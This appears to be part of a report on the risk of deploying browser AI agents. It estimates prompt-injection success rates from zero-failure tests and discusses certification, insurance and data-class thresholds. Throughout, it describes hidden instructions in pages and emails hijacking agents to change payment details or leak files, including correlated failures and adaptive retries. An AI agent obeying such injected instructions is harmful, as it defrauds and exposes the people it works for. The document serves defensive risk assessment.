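An agent that saves money on average can still be a bad choice, partly because one attack can reach many people at once. Anthropic points out that a single instruction on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Suppose 500 employees' agents read the same malicious supplier notice, and such attacks succeed 0.3% of the time. If the agents failed independently, the notice would hijack one or two of them. But they all run the same model behind the same safeguards, so most malicious notices will probably hijack none of them, and a rare one will hijack hundreds. The average is the same, but hundreds of hijackings in one afternoon could overwhelm the company.

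Some losses are also large enough to end a business. With $N$ tasks a year, the chance of at least one successful attack is

$R = 1 - (1 - eq)^N \approx Neq,$

where the approximation holds if $R$ is small. For 1,000 tasks, an exposure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a success rate of 3.8%, $R$ is about 3.8% a year, or 18% over five years. A multinational could treat a £2 million loss as a cost of doing business, but a firm with reserves of £1 million could not. Such a firm should first decide what annual chance of ruin it would accept. If it chooses 0.1%, the highest acceptable success rate is 0.1%, which is stricter than the 0.325% that the average allows. If ten clerks use the agent for 10,000 tasks a year, the limit falls to 0.01%.

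Legal duties apply however large the saving is. A hospital, for example, still needs an agreement that covers the browser feature. The calculation can also leave out the people who suffer most from a leak, because patients' losses count in the hospital's $L$ only if the hospital includes them.

### What a result of zero shows

If each attack works with probability $q$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of $n$ attempts fail is $(1 - q)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a test in which every attack failed, at 95% confidence, is the rate that would produce such a result 5% of the time:

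$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \dfrac{3}{n}.$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut to surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 patients: use $3/n$ as the upper limit on the complication rate, where $n$ is the number of patients. By the same formula, Anthropic's browser test, which recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. In the bottom row of the first table, that rate would cost £46 per task.

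| Rate the test should rule out | Trials needed if no attack succeeds | Trials needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% or more | 30,000 | 47,000 |

If all 1,290 attempts in Anthropic's test were independent, the upper limit on the success rate of a single attempt would be 0.23%. They probably weren't independent, because the attacks that worked without safeguards clustered in a few scenarios. The limit for a single attempt therefore lies somewhere between 0.23% and 2.3%, which is the limit on the share of scenarios that an attacker can break in ten tries.

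The upper limit is higher than the most likely rate, so using it everywhere leads to odd decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits chosen out of caution can backfire in later decision calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. A finance director who multiplied the highest plausible exposure rate, success rate and loss would reject almost any tool.

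A best estimate of the attack success rate is more suitable for calculating the average cost. If every rate seemed equally likely before the test, the estimate after $n$ failed attacks is $1/(n + 2)$, or 0.76% for 129 scenarios. Another common starting assumption gives about half that. The paper on priors recommends using existing knowledge rather than assuming none. Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards looked strong until the company used a harder test, so the estimate should be higher than a clean result alone would suggest. The upper limit is still the right figure for a firm assessing whether it might be ruined.

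All of this assumes random trials. The clerk can measure mistakes on a random sample of 300 invoices from last year's files, but nobody can draw a random sample of next year's attacks. Anthropic selected its scenarios so that the agent always saw the attack. They may be harder than anything the clerk will face, because professionals wrote the attacks, or easier, because a criminal will look for the kind of page on which the agent is weakest. A test with 3,000 trials can therefore detect an attack success rate of 0.1%, but only for attacks like those it contains. If all 3,000 are variations on one trick with a forwarded email, the employer would learn more from 300 different attacks.

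An attacker who fails can also try again. At a success rate of 0.1%, a hundred independent attempts have a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once, and a thousand have a 63% chance. Measured rates rise more slowly than this, as they did on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the expected-loss formula, each attempt counts as another exposure, so someone who sends the clerk a hundred malicious emails in a year raises the exposure rate from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. The employer can limit the damage by pausing the agent the first time the safeguards catch an attack, until a person has looked at the mailbox, but this works only if the safeguards detect failed attempts.

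### Criteria from certifiers and insurers

AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, comes closest to a published criterion. It requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether an agent's actions exceed its authority, and it recommends adversarial testing, including prompt injection, at least as often. Its requirements don't set a maximum number of successful attacks, and AIUC leaves that limit to the organisation that deploys the agent. AIUC also advised the Financial Stability Board against using universal numerical thresholds to judge how important an AI system is. AIUC distinguishes a certificate, which shows conformity with stated criteria, from an assessment of the agent as the customer has configured it, and treats neither as a guarantee of safety.

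Sigman (2026), who works for the auditor Schellman, describes in *What is AIUC-1?* how a company gets the certificate, usually in four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and protections and helps to close them. It then tests the agent by attacking it, and an outside auditor, such as Schellman or the British standards body BSI, examines the evidence. BSI assesses policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The evidence about hidden instructions therefore comes mainly from AIUC's tests.

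AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares it to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money on claims if it certified unsafe agents. That is reasonable, but it holds only if AIUC insures many of the agents it certifies and the policies cover the losses that matter to customers. Zeltser also notes that the vendor chooses which agent to certify, so the certificate may not cover the browser product. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

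The number of tests can also mislead. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification involves more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, and that ElevenLabs was the first company to obtain insurance based on it. The policy covers voice agents, not browser agents. Even for a browser agent, the simulations would be spread over several risks. If 1,000 of them tested hidden instructions and all 1,000 attacks failed, the 95% limit would be 0.3%, which only just meets the requirement in the bottom row of the first table.

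Other schemes sort systems into risk tiers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* call for independent audits according to risk and after significant changes. These tiers help an organisation decide how much evidence to collect, but they don't determine how much risk it may accept.

An insurance quote could help with that, because the premium reflects an outsider's estimate of the loss. In the first table, the expected attack loss on 1,000 tasks at a 3.8% success rate ranges from £760 to £76,000 a year. If an insurer quoted £20,000 to cover exactly that loss, the employer would have reason to doubt the lowest figure, though insurers with little claims history may add a large margin.

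Such cover is hard to identify at present. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats, including hijacked browser agents, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found no product that expressly covered or excluded the risk of combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication, and it recommends changing the agent's configuration before looking for insurance. No product covered losses from one model's failure hitting many insured companies at once. None expressly covered staff use of unapproved AI, and several exclusions applied to it. These findings are based on what insurers claim in public, so actual policies may be less generous. General liability policies may not help, because the body that drafts standard American policies introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026, according to the law firm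 Fenwick.

### Comparing the agent with people

An employer could also allow an agent that does no worse than the employee. This is a fair standard for mistakes if both do the same tasks under the same checks, but showing that the agent meets it takes a lot of data. Suppose the clerk makes a serious error in 2% of invoices and the agent in 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at 95% confidence, the employer would need about 2,300 invoices from each, which is more than two years of work. Archived invoices would make the test faster, because somebody can check the clerk's old entries against the originals while the agent enters the same invoices in a copy of the portal.

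For attacks, the obvious human baseline is the result of a phishing exercise, in which an employer sends its staff fake malicious emails. Suppose 4% of recipients type in their password. It is tempting to conclude that an agent with an attack success rate of 3.8% is about as safe, but there are several problems with the comparison:

- The emails differ in difficulty. A fake parcel notice sent to the whole company is not equivalent to an attack that a professional has written for one model.
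- People fail separately. An email that fools one clerk may make the next one suspicious enough to warn the others, whereas copies of the same model will often fail together.
- The agent's risk may come on top of the clerk's. If the clerk still reads the inbox, the attacker can try both.
- A stolen password may be useless without a second login step, but an agent is already logged in.

A fairer test would give the clerk and the agent the same malicious emails, including forged invoices, and count how many lead to a changed bank account number or a disclosed document. If the agent did better, the employer would still need to consider how many accounts one successful email could reach. Doing better than people is also an easy standard to meet where people do badly, as the testers in Anthropic's coding study did with dangerous commands.

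### Conditions for four classes of data

The conditions in the table were derived for this report, and no regulator or standards body has endorsed them. They assume 1,000 tasks a year, an exposure rate of 1 in 1,000 and £6.50 per task to cover attacks. They also assume that the organisation could absorb a loss of £100,000 but would accept at most a 0.1% annual chance of losing £2 million.

| | Public | Internal | Confidential | Regulated |
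|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pharmacy opening hours | Stock levels on a staff dashboard | Supplier invoices, contracts | Patient records |
| Assumed loss per successful attack | £1,000 | £100,000 | £2 million | £2 million, plus harm to patients |
| Highest attack success rate | No limit | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Adaptive attack trials, all unsuccessful | None | 45 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Consistency | Spot checks | 300 varied tasks without a serious error | As for internal, plus 30 tasks repeated eight times each | As for confidential, and a person checks every entry |
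| Site limits | Browser profile with no logins | Approved internal sites only | Approved sites, through an account restricted to the task | As for confidential, showing only the fields the task needs |
| Reversibility | No requirement | Backups of anything the agent can change | A second person approves payments, new bank details and outgoing files | As for confidential, and the agent's account cannot delete records |
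| Logging | Browser history | Agent's actions recorded separately from the user's | As for internal, with an alert and a pause after a blocked attack | As for confidential, kept as long as the law requires |
| Contract | Ordinary terms | Business account | No training on the data, and an agreed retention period | Terms that cover the browser feature by name, and any assessment the law requires |

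For public data, the agent would be worth using even if every attack succeeded, because the expected loss would be only £1 per task. The 6.5% limit for internal data is the rate at which the agent breaks even, and 45 trials are just enough to show that the true rate is lower. For confidential data, the limit comes from the annual chance of a £2 million loss. Regulated data has the same limit, but the contract and any required assessment come first, because no test result can replace them.

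The consistency conditions follow from the cost of errors. If the agent makes no serious errors in 300 varied tasks, its true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. If the clerk catches half of the errors, fewer than one invoice in 200 will contain an uncaught error, as the calculation assumed. The repeated runs help identify tasks that the agent fails only some of the time. An agent that fails a task one time in four has a 90% chance of failing it at least once in eight runs.

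Trials for confidential and regulated data must use the product and settings that the organisation will deploy, and the attackers must adapt to the safeguards as well as to the model. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version, different safety settings and wider permissions. At the current pace of releases, a test of 3,000 attacks may be out of date within a few months.

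Few organisations can run such a test themselves, and Anthropic's published browser test is less than half that size even if every attempt counts separately. Reducing the possible loss is usually more practical. If the restricted account and the second approval keep the worst loss from an invoice attack below £50,000, the break-even success rate rises to 13%, and 22 unsuccessful adaptive attacks would be enough to show that the true rate is lower. But the employer would have to be sure of the £50,000 limit, including the cost of exposing anything confidential the agent can still read.

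The most serious objection to thresholds like these is that an attack success rate can change as attackers adapt. A confidence limit doesn't account for this, because it covers only chance variation among the attacks in the test. A published threshold also gives developers a target to train for. Leung and colleagues repeat Simon Willison's verdict that in security, a filter that stops 95% of known attacks gets "a failing grade". On this view, an organisation should remove one of the three ingredients of data theft instead of estimating probabilities.

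That advice suits an agent that only reads internal pages, but the invoice task needs all three ingredients, so the employer has to either accept some probability of loss or give the task up. Restrictions can also fail, for instance when the second person approves a false account number without checking it. The objection does mean that the thresholds are more useful for rejecting a product than for accepting one. If known attacks succeed too often, new ones will probably succeed at least as often. If all known attacks fail, the employer still needs to limit the loss a successful attack could cause. The error thresholds are more dependable because ordinary invoices don't change in response to the agent, but the employer still needs to test a new sample when a supplier redesigns its invoices or the portal changes.
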